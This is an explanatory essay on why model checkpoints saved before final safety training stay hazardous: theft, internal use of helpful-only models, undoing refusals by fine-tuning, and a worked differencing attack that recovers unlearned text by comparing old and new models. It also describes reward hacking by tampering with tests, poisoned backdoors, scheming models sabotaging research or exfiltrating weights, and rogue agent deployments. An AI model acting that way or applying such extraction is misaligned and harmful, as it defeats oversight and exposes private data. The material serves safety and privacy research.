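# Final safety training and the hazards of earlier model checkpoints

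## The models saved during training and the final safety pass

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Developers save the weights many times during a training run, which lasts weeks or months. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint (company reports often say "snapshot") and is a working model, though some perform poorly.

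Safety training tends to come late. Suppose a company spends the last two weeks of a three-month project training its model to refuse requests for help with weapons or with breaking into computers. The model it releases usually refuses, but the company also has a few hundred checkpoints from the previous eleven weeks, none of which had the refusal training. Whether that is a problem depends on three easily confused questions: whether an earlier checkpoint is hazardous at all, whether anyone can access and run it, and how much of its hazard passes into later models.

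### What one training run leaves on disk

A developer can use a full checkpoint to resume a training run where it stopped. Wan, Han and colleagues report in *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) that a full checkpoint at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, contains the model's weights, the optimizer's state (running statistics that the training algorithm uses to calculate the next change to each weight), the data loader's state and the step count. The weights alone are enough to run the model, or to fine-tune it with a fresh optimizer.

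Outsiders can do the same once a checkpoint is public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from a public checkpoint of the small open model OLMo 2 1B, saved at step 1,907,359 with its optimizer state, and continued training with some of the data swapped. New checkpoints were saved every 1,000 updates at first and every 200 in the last stages, which shows how quickly they can accumulate.

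Few developers publish what happens during a training run. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model family, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It released the intermediate checkpoints and a timetable for the 32-billion-weight version, which took about 56 days to train.

Pretraining came first and took most of the time. The model learned to predict text from 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments), over roughly 44 days including restarts after crashes. Checkpoints at this stage are mainly insurance, since a hardware fault without a recent save would throw away days of work. Next came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering. The team did this twice in parallel, merged the two results and ran evaluations to choose a checkpoint, so even this short stage produced several candidate models. After another day of training on long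 documents they had the base model, meaning the model before its training to follow instructions or refuse requests. (The line is blurrier than the name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put some instruction data into midtraining.)

Instruction tuning followed, in which the model learns from example answers. The team ran it at four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then took about 12 more to evaluate and merge the results. The next stage was preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last was reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for the outcomes of its actions. RL took about five days, at least one of them lost to instability. After the release, the team continued the best RL run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1, which made the previously final model an intermediate checkpoint.

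Olmo 3 has no separate safety stage at the end of training, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, does. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a last round of RL for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the fourth of the pipeline's five stages restarted from the base model, with about 800,000 training examples.

Around the time of release, developers also prepare release candidates and compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits and so run on cheaper hardware. They may also make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but was never trained to refuse harmful ones or has had that training removed. "Model artefact" is the general term for any of these stored forms. An interim model is a checkpoint that someone runs, tests or uses before the final safety pass is complete.

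People and programs often load these files to use unfinished models, not only to recover from crashes, the textbook reason for saving checkpoints. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted how often people on ByteDance's platform needed to load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that had saved it. They counted 1,870 loads to resume pretraining, 13,080 to hand a model from one stage to another, and 19,844 to run evaluations. Crash recovery accounts for only about 5% of that total, though its true share is probably higher because the count excludes restarts on the same arrangement. Under the platform's older practice, each conversion to a new arrangement also uploaded a new copy to storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2024) adds further uses, including studying how learning unfolds and trying out alternatives without disturbing a deployed model.

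Newer tools make checkpoints even harder to inventory. *LayerCheck* (2026) proposes saving only the model layers that have changed enough since their last save, then rebuilding a full checkpoint after a crash from layers of different ages. *LLMTailor* (2026) also assembles resumable checkpoints from parts, and calls the result a "Frankenstein" checkpoint. A company that tracked only whole-model files would miss these separately saved parts.

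### What the final safety pass changes

A final safety pass is any safety fine-tuning, unlearning or similar training at or near the end of the pipeline. The most common kind trains the model's answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's two-step version in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

In the first step a reasoning model receives a risky prompt together with the relevant safety policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers keep its reasoning and its answer, strip the policy out of the prompt, filter out unsafe answers with another model, and train on what remains. The new model thereby learns to reason about the policy without having it in front of it. The second step is RL. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly complied or refused. For GPT-5 the company switched to a product of two scores:

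r = h × s

Here s measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, and h measures how much it helps the user, either directly or by offering a safe alternative. Both run from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions for something dangerous may have h = 1, but their reward is 0 because s = 0. A curt refusal has s = 1 but h close to 0, so its reward is also close to 0. A safe general overview might have h = 0.6 and get a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards such answers.

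OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, using a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The newer method gave safer answers to dual-use questions, those with both innocent and harmful uses, and did about as well as refusal training on plainly malicious ones. But in one of the paper's examples, o3 gave full calculations for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the same question sounded a little more suspicious. The knowledge was in the weights both times, and refusal training had changed when the model revealed it. The newer method also works on the model's answers and does not try to delete its knowledge.

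In unlearning, a developer tries to change a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous virus, or the influence of chosen data, such as one person's medical records. Most methods adjust the weights of an existing model. Exact unlearning instead retrains the model without the unwanted data, which for a large model can mean paying for most of the training again. Both approaches produce a new set of weights and leave the copies saved earlier unchanged.

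Some final passes aim at general conduct. Apertus 1.5, another open model family, ends with a short alignment stage in which a judge model compares each answer with a written charter and comments on how the answer could follow it more closely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the version with 8 billion weights went through this stage, but that the developers chose to release the 70-billion-weight version as the checkpoint from just before it.

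### Protections that stay on the server

Besides training their models, companies screen prompts and answers with separate classifiers, limit who gets access, monitor use and add standing instructions to every conversation. These safeguards can have a measurable effect. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where such instructions apply, than through the programming interface without them. Anthropic also found that, on most of its cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor with safeguards off and about as capable with them on.

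The classifiers and monitoring are separate from the model's weights. Someone who copies the finished model to another server gets its trained refusals, which they can remove by fine-tuning, but not these external safeguards. A copy of an earlier checkpoint may lack the refusals as well. Inside the company, the external safeguards protect an interim model only if staff run it behind them.

### One product, at least eight models

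Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released that February, lists what the company tested for catastrophic risks during training:

- several "helpful, honest, and harmless" snapshots, meaning models that had been through broad safety training
- several helpful-only snapshots, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards and harmlessness training
- the final release candidate

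There was also the base model, from which Anthropic trained two more variants to check whether Opus 4.6's written reasoning contained hidden information. If "several" means only two, the total is eight models under one product name, and the real number is surely higher.

A model that declines every question about virology will score badly on a virology test however capable it is, so testers measure its full ability with a helpful-only variant, which has the refusals removed. For its automated tests on weapons-related biology, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot reached. Trials with human experts take longer, so those used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, which, judging by the automated tests, was about as capable in the relevant areas as the released model. A model with roughly the biological skill of Opus 4.6, but with its refusal training removed, therefore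 existed before release.

Such variants can stay in use after the project that produced them ends. When Anthropic examined Opus 4.6 for signs relevant to its welfare, it used the helpful-only version of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to conduct and score the test conversations. There were about 2,400 conversations for each model compared.

### What can be wrong with an artefact, and how it does harm

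Four kinds of hazard matter here, and one file can carry several of them.

- Dangerous knowledge or skill without refusals. A capable base model has this by default, and a helpful-only model has it by design.
- Memorised private data, such as a phone number from a web page that the model can reproduce digit for digit.
- Misaligned behaviour, where the model pursues something its developers did not want. A common form is reward hacking: earning reward in training without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the test that was supposed to check the work.
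- Hidden behaviour that an attacker planted by poisoning the training data. Such a model might write sound code until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and insert a security hole when it does.

An earlier checkpoint can be more or less dangerous than the final model, depending on the hazard. A checkpoint from the first week of pretraining hasn't learned to refuse requests, but it also has little skill. The base model lacks any reward hacking that the model later picks up during RL, so it may be safer in that respect. A poisoned document can affect every checkpoint saved after the model was trained on it. The worst checkpoint for misuse is probably a late one saved just before the safety pass, because it has nearly all of the final model's ability.

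A hazardous model saved on disk does no harm until someone uses it. The obvious route to harm is theft or a leak, which matters most when the hazard is dangerous knowledge, because a thief can choose the least restricted copy.

Some developers publish their models' earlier checkpoints, so nobody has to steal them. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 public checkpoints, a base model and two later stages for each of seven model families. The developers of the three fully open models in *Represented but misread* (2026) published a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. Those three models have only seven or eight billion weights each and are used for research, so the added danger is likely small. Publishing a frontier model's earlier checkpoints would be more dangerous.

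A model can pose a risk through internal use even if its weights never leave the company. Anthropic, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities this way. The company did not think the risk was significant for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

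A model can also do damage through its own actions during training or testing. Developers give models tools at these stages, including the ability to run code, and a badly contained model can misuse them well before a release candidate is ready for approval.

Saved models can also be reused to build later ones, through their weights or through text they generate. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a family in which a model with 2 billion weights grew into one with 5 billion, then 9 and finally 120, each new model starting from a trained checkpoint of the one before. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 its initial behaviour by training it on written reasoning from earlier Claude models, most of it from Opus 4.5.

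## Why changing the last copy leaves earlier copies as they were

A safety pass loads the current weights, uses its training examples to work out a small adjustment to each one, and adds it. If θ stands for the weights before the pass and Δ for the total of its adjustments, the developer ends up with

θ′ = θ + Δ

and saves θ′ as a new file. The file with θ in it stays where it was, and anyone who loads it gets the same model as the day before. That remains true until someone deletes the file, overwrites it, or puts that copy through safety training too. Ordinary software behaves the same way: fixing version 5 of a program does nothing for a laptop that still runs version 4.

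In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) downloaded s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The model gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful prompts. They then trained their copy on 1,000 examples of refusals, which took about ten minutes on eight GPUs. This lowered the figure to 0.8% but left the copy on Hugging Face unchanged.

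### Chance times harm

The risk from one model artefact over, say, a year is the chance that someone reaches or runs it, multiplied by the harm to expect if they do:

risk = p × h

The chance p depends on things like access controls, how many people have logins and how long the company keeps the file. The harm h depends on what the weights can do and who is using them. A final safety pass lowers h for the new file but not p, because a model with refusal training is as easy to copy as one without. It changes neither p nor h for the older files.

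Adding up p × h over every file would overstate the total, since a thief with ten nearly identical checkpoints can do little more damage than a thief with one.

### The case for relying on the final pass

For a public product, p is effectively 1 because the product is released for people to run. A final pass therefore lowers h where p is highest, which is a good reason to spend effort there. The rest of the case for focusing on the final pass is that the other artefacts hardly matter, because earlier models are weaker, base models are hard to use, stored files stay inside the company, and most harm comes through public products.

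In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, argued against a similar outlook in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR called this outlook a focus on pre-deployment testing, in which a company checks that the model is safe and that its own security is sufficient before the public gets access. METR saw this focus in the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in the past work of outside testers, including its own.

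This is how regulators and manufacturers treat cars, toys and medicines, where the main danger is to the customer. METR accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. It also says that pre-deployment testing can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model's public interface for hacking, and is probably necessary. METR was writing about testing rather than safety training, but both focus on the model about to be released.

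### Earlier does not always mean weaker

The first premise holds for checkpoints from early in pretraining, but it may not hold for the one saved just before the safety pass. Huang and colleagues measured reasoning and harmfulness along a simplified training pipeline. Their reasoning measure is the average score on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

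| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model at the start | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After refusal training with short, fixed reasoning | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusal training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The model from immediately before the safety pass, s1.1-32B, is both the most capable and the most harmful in the table. The starting model does fit the premise, since it is weaker and less harmful than that model. Two other reasoning models built on the same starting model also lost accuracy on the science questions after either kind of refusal training. For one of them, LIMO, the long-reasoning version of the training didn't reduce harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

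These are small academic experiments, and no company would want to release a model that had lost half its reasoning score. Some of that loss may come from training the model to think briefly. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek also meant R1's last round of RL to refine the model's reasoning, so the earlier checkpoint in that pipeline may well be somewhat weaker.

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. Researchers are trying to reduce this drop. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse.

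Even if the final pass caused no loss of capability, the checkpoint from just before it would be as strong as the final model. If the pass does reduce capability, the earlier checkpoint is stronger. It is weaker only if the pass also adds capability, which refusal training isn't designed to do.

### Getting answers out of a base model

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, found that the base version of LLaMA-2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored close to chance on tasks given without examples. When they put worked examples in the prompt, its performance correlated significantly with that of versions they had trained to follow instructions. The same pattern held in the other models they tried. A correlation doesn't mean equal scores, and the instruction-tuned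 versions had seen far more examples. Still, a base model is easier to use than it looks, since a few examples in a prompt take almost no effort to add.

Better sampling can also help. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability a language model assigns to text x and α is greater than 1. This shifts the odds towards answers that were already likely. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

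Nobody can calculate this directly, because that would mean listing every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead writes a draft, rewrites everything after a random point, and chooses which version to keep using a rule that favours the more probable text. It repeats this many times. With this method and no further training, base models came close to their RL-trained versions on mathematics problems and beat them on some coding tasks. The method takes extra computation for each answer and requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights has. They tested it only on small models, of about 7 billion weights or fewer.

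*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for results like these. It found that base models could already generate the lines of reasoning that their RL-trained versions produced, so RL had mostly made the good ones more frequent. It also found that distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. A base model saved before distillation may therefore be weaker in a way that prompting can't fix. RL methods have changed since the paper came out, so the finding about RL may not hold for the largest recent training runs.

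Developers now put reasoning and tool use into pretraining, which makes base models easier to use. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an open base model whose training included a stage dedicated to these skills. Given no examples, the model solved 60.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, on a single attempt. On olympiad-style mathematics questions, it got 88.7% right in at least one of eight attempts.

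Not every base model is this easy to use. Yandex also tested a larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, and its scores stayed near zero in every setting tested for reasoning without examples. But with one worked example, it solved 38.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

Base models are harder to use than chat models, though the gap varies a lot and is probably shrinking. The difficulty also matters less here than it seems, because many of the models a company keeps aren't base models. Helpful-only models and late snapshots follow instructions well.

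### Fifty copies and one lock

Companies do try to keep their weights private. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND (2024), an American research institute, noted that the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or stop.

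If the protection fails, however, a thief needs only two other things to run the model, according to RAND. One is the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million.

How much the number of copies matters depends on whether they share the same protection. Suppose a company has 50 copies of a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being obtained by someone unauthorized.

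- If the 50 chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.
- If the company deletes all but five, that falls to about 0.5%.
- If all 50 sit behind one lock, so that a thief gets either everything or nothing, it is 0.1%.

If one lock protects all the copies, deleting 45 of them doesn't change the chance of a theft. It may still reduce the harm if the company includes the least restricted files in the 45.

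Real storage is somewhere in between. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reported that RAND identified at least five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an interface, and installation on customers' own premises. Copies in such different places are unlikely to share all the same protections, though one stolen administrator password might give access to several. A company that doesn't know how many copies it has can't do even the simple calculation.

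### Harm before release

METR's objections to relying on pre-deployment testing all concern harms that don't require a public product, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent them. Someone could steal the weights. Employees could secretly misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons. The model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's computers.

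METR adds that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end the risk from public users by withdrawing the model, and the risk from employees by stopping them from using it. But as long as the company has the weights, someone might steal them, even if nobody trains or runs the model again.

METR therefore recommended that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier. It also recommended that they secure their weights before developing anything more powerful, and monitor how staff and AI agents use the models they have. It wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for handling them, with stronger protection for whistleblowers. Early testing shows how large h is while there is still time to act, and security lowers p.

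Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

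Stix and colleagues ask what protects people from a model during that time. A company can use a model at any stage of its safety development, including before it has any safeguards. Their example is a helpful-only model. If one powers an internal tool, staff can use abilities that are unavailable in the public version. Because safeguards often make a model less capable, the company may also be tempted to use weaker safeguards internally, where it has less reason to worry about its reputation. Some companies may also let employees fine-tune base models, which creates variants that are hard to track.

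Internal models may also have unusual permissions, such as writing the code that trains the next model. The main risk the report describes here is a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't want. If a company used such a model to automate its AI research, the model could plant flaws in later models.

The report recommends testing models for scheming before any internal use and limiting each model to the staff who need it, under the supervision of a dedicated board. It also proposes sharing key information with selected government agencies and drawing up joint emergency plans. It recommends security at level 4 or higher on RAND's five-level scale by the time internal models can replace a top AI researcher. Most of these measures restrict who can run a model and for what purpose, so they would work whether or not the model had been through final safety training.

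Stix and colleagues admit that their comparison of internal and public models is speculative, because outsiders could see little of what companies did. They also do not cover theft or most kinds of misuse.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think the agents could have made these deployments highly robust. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone being told, so the exercise falls well short of an audit.

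Public products may well account for most harmful incidents, since they have by far the most users. But METR and Apollo worry mainly about rare, severe events, and past incident counts are a poor guide to those.

### What a thief gains from an older checkpoint

There is a better argument for not worrying much about old checkpoints, at least where theft is concerned. Suppose a thief can take the finished weights and cheaply fine-tune away the refusals. An older checkpoint without refusals would then save a little time and not much else. What matters is the added harm:

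added harm = h(older checkpoint) − h(finished model after the thief has retrained it)

If retraining is cheap and works well, this is close to zero. RAND makes the related point that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it.

The argument has limits even when safety training is easy to undo. It assumes that a thief can reach the finished weights as easily as the old ones, which would be wrong if a company guarded its release model closely but left earlier checkpoints on a research server. It also assumes that retraining restores any ability that safety training removed. In the *Safety Tax* experiment, refusal training lowered the model's reasoning score from 63.4% to 32.5%, and removing the refusals might not reverse that loss. The argument also doesn't apply to internal use, where nobody needs to steal the weights.

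The main weakness of the argument that earlier checkpoints add little hazard is that it depends on final passes being easy to undo. Suppose, for illustration, that h = 100 for the checkpoint from the day before the pass. If a thief can retrain the finished model back to 95, the older checkpoint adds only 5. But if the developer finds a more thorough unlearning method, and the thief can't get the finished model above 10, the older checkpoint adds 90 and becomes the obvious file to steal. If the same security protects both files, a thief who gets in is no worse off than before the developer found the better method.

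## Experiments on models saved before unlearning

A thief can sometimes undo unlearning by fine-tuning the finished model a little. Exact unlearning, which researchers widely regard as the gold standard for removing private data, should prevent this because the retrained model never saw the unwanted data. An older checkpoint may then be the only place where the data survives. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could extract from such a checkpoint in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (first titled *Breaking the Gold Standard*).

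The attacker has access to two models, one from before the unlearning and one from after it. This access can be to both sets of weights or to an interface that returns each model's probabilities for the next word. The attacker also knows the beginning of each removed passage and tries to recover the rest.

The main experiments used Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, and Meta's Llama2-7b, with 7 billion. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned each on a full dataset to make the old model. To make the new model, they fine-tuned the same pretrained weights again with a random 10% of the data left out. They didn't need to repeat the pretraining, because the left-out data had entered only during fine-tuning.

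They used three public benchmarks:

- MUSE, from which they took BBC news articles published after August 2023. The removed 10% came to about 240,000 tokens. The attacker knows the first half of each sentence.
- TOFU, a set of questions and answers about authors whom GPT-4 invented. The attacker knows the question.
- WMDP, a benchmark about dangerous knowledge. This experiment used only its harmless part, 5,300 sentences from ordinary biology papers, and again the attacker knows the first half of each.

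### The old checkpoint still has the data

On MUSE, the new Llama2-7b model completed 1.3% of the removed passages exactly. It had never seen them, so those endings were presumably easy to guess. The old model completed 38.4%. When Wu and colleagues used the two models together, the figure rose to 43.8%.

The table gives the share of removed passages that came back in full. The third and fourth rows are TOFU runs, and the last row is a test on made-up patient records. For Mixtral, a larger model, Wu and colleagues used a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights.

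| Dataset and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Llama2-7b | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Mixtral-8x7B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| Patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The checkpoint saved before unlearning still contains the data, and for Llama2-7b this accounts for nearly all of the leak. Giving an attacker that checkpoint raises the leak from 1.3% to 38.4%, and adding the new model raises it by only another 5.4 percentage points.

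The second finding is that the new model helps an attacker recover the removed passages even though it contains none of them, because the difference between the two models shows what the developer removed. For Phi-1.5 on MUSE, using the new model alongside the old one more than doubled the recovery rate. For Mixtral, the old model alone scored barely higher than the new one, and comparing the two tripled the old model's score. Comparing the models also improved extraction on WMDP.

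The experiment on patient records shows how this could affect a person. Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 1,000 medical notes in the format clinics use, each with a name, a date of birth and a visit date. They fine-tuned a model on all the notes, then retrained it without 100 of them. Given only the name and dates from the top of each removed note, the retrained model reproduced none of the 100 in full. The original reproduced 14, including symptoms, findings and treatment plan, and the two models used together reproduced 21.

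### How the comparison works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking from the likely ones. Wu and colleagues combine the probabilities from the two models with this formula:

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to a word, q is the score the formula gives that word, and w is a number the attacker chooses. With w = 0 the formula gives the new model's probabilities, and with w = 1 it gives the old model's. When w is greater than 1, the score goes past the old model's probability, even further from the new model's.

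If w = 2, the formula simplifies to q = p_old² / p_new. Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.30 in the old model. In the new model, the first falls to 0.10 and the second stays at 0.30.

- First word: 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.9
- Second word: 0.30² / 0.30 = 0.3

The old model's probabilities alone don't favor either word. After the comparison, the first word scores three times as high as the second because its probability fell when the developer removed the data. This drop suggests that the word came from the removed passage. The attacker adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word.

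The formula comes from treating the old model as a blend. Imagine a model that has learned the removed passages perfectly, with probabilities q. The old model lies somewhere between this imaginary model and the new one:

log p_old = (1 − λ) log p_new + λ log q

λ represents how far the old model had got towards memorising the passages. Solving for log q gives the attack formula, with w = 1/λ. Training the old model more on the passages increases λ, so the best w should fall, and Wu and colleagues found that it does.

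Dividing by a tiny probability can give nonsense words high scores. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a million in the old model and one in ten trillion in the new one would score 10, far higher than both sensible words above. The attack therefore discards very unlikely words before scoring the rest. If the cutoff is too strict, it discards useful words as well.

These recovery rates aren't a ceiling. ETHICIST, an earlier method for extracting training data from a single model, recovered 7.3% of the TOFU passages from Phi-1.5, against 12.0% for the comparison. Using the two methods together gave 15.3%. (For ETHICIST, the attacker also had half of the data that stayed in the training set.)

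### Can unlearning make things worse?

Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning may increase the risk of a privacy leak. That is true for an attacker who has both the original model and the unlearned one, but most attackers may have only the unlearned model.

If the company's current model is open to everyone and has not undergone unlearning, any attacker can recover 38.4% of the passages, based on the Llama2-7b figures. After unlearning, an attacker can recover 1.3% from the new model alone, or 43.8% if they also have the old one. Unlearning therefore helps attackers recover more passages on average only if more than about 87% of them have the old model. For Phi-1.5 on the same data, the threshold is about 44%.

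So unlearning is still useful for a company that keeps old checkpoints reasonably private. It could backfire for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded the first version can also download the second, and comparing the two helps them recover the very passages that someone wanted removed.

Unlearning methods that take less compute than retraining don't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tried six variants that adjust the existing model's weights. Some run training in reverse on the unwanted text, and others treat that text as an example of a bad answer. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, comparing the old and new models recovered between 7.3% and 9.0% of the passages, against 12.0% after exact unlearning and 7.0% with the old model alone.

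Comparing the old and new models probably helped the attacker less here because most of these methods damaged the model in other ways, so the differences reflected more than the removed text. The variant that did the least damage to the model's other answers also gave the attacker the most, 9.0%, so cleaner removal seems to make the removed text easier to recover. Wu and colleagues also set w to 1.2 in these tests, below their usual 2, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

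They tested two defences on MUSE with Phi-1.5. The first added unrelated text during retraining to try to blur the difference. Using ten times as much unrelated text as removed text more than doubled the computation needed for retraining, but lowered the recovery rate only slightly. The second defence added random noise to every weight update. Enough noise reduced the recovery rate to roughly that of the old model alone, but left the new model barely more useful than it had been before fine-tuning.

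### Where the idea came from

Database researchers have long known about differencing attacks, in which someone compares two harmless answers to learn a secret. For example, if a company publishes its total payroll on Monday and again on Friday, and one person left in between, anyone can work out that person's salary by subtracting one total from the other.

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to image classifiers. In the paper's scenario, a developer trains a model and uploads it to a cloud company, which runs it for customers. Someone asks for their picture to be deleted, so the developer has the model unlearn it and uploads the new version. The cloud company has then held both sets of weights, and customers have been able to query both versions.

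The cloud company can try to rebuild the picture. During training, each image changes the weights in a particular direction, so subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives an estimate of the deleted image's effect. The company starts with a dummy image, calculates the direction in which it would change the old model's weights, and keeps adjusting the image until the two directions match. Hu and colleagues recovered recognisable images this way after both exact and approximate unlearning. They started with the easiest case, in which the developer had removed a single picture.

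Customers see only the model's answers, so they can learn less. For each class, they prepare about ten test images that the old model classifies with high confidence, then send the same images to the new model. The class where confidence drops most is probably the one that lost data. A customer could learn that the developer had removed pictures of a certain kind, but not what they looked like.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that even very simple models have this weakness. They worked largely with linear regression, which predicts a number, such as income, by multiplying each fact about a person by a weight and adding up the results. Write x for the deleted person's record, β⁺ for the weights before deletion and β⁻ for the weights after full retraining. The two are related by

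C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

where α is a single unknown number and C is a table describing how the facts in the data vary together. The attacker doesn't have the private data but can estimate C from public data about similar people.

The attacker still has to find α. Such models usually include a constant, so every record has an extra entry equal to 1. If the left side is (8, 0.2), the attacker divides both numbers by 0.2 to make the last entry 1. This gives (40, 1), so the person's first entry, perhaps their age, was 40.

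On income data from the American Community Survey, this produced almost perfect copies of the deleted records. Bertran and colleagues also ran one of the best tests for whether a record was in the training data, and on these models it did little better than guessing. The models seemed to pose almost no privacy risk before anyone asked for deletion, but the deletion created a risk for the person who requested it. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a way of training that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model.

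Wu and colleagues extended the idea to text generation, where the removed material can be a whole paragraph. Their attack compares the probabilities the models assign to each word, so it also works without the weights if an interface exposes those probabilities.

### What if the company deletes the original?

Other researchers doubt that attackers often see both models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, argue that assuming access to both is often unrealistic because companies typically replace the old model as soon as the new one is ready, partly to comply with privacy rules. They call this the "instant overwrite" principle. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, likewise let their attacker query only the final model, which they consider closer to how companies release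 models.

The objection is sound for some services. Suppose a hospital runs a model on its own servers, shows users the answers but no probabilities, and deletes the old weights and every backup on the day it unlearns a patient's record. A later attacker would have nothing to compare the new model against and, going by the patient-record figures above, would recover none of the removed notes in full. Wu and colleagues accept that their attack may not be possible on closed models, or when the attacker didn't save enough output in advance.

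But replacing the model that customers use is much easier than deleting every copy of it. The assumption fails in at least three situations:

- The developer published the old weights. It can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers.
- Backups or research copies survive, perhaps including automatic ones like those on ByteDance's platform.
- Someone saved the old model's outputs while it was still available. They need its probabilities for the right passage, so they must have queried that passage already or collected a great deal of output in the hope of catching it.

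In the scenario from Hu and colleagues, a cloud company that hosts a model and receives each new version may also keep the previous one without the developer knowing.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Naderloui and colleagues conclude that deleting the original model makes unlearning safe. Zheng and colleagues studied image classifiers that had unlearned an entire class, and could identify that class using only the new model. One of their methods uses the model to generate a typical image for each class, then looks for the class where the model's predictions are unusual.

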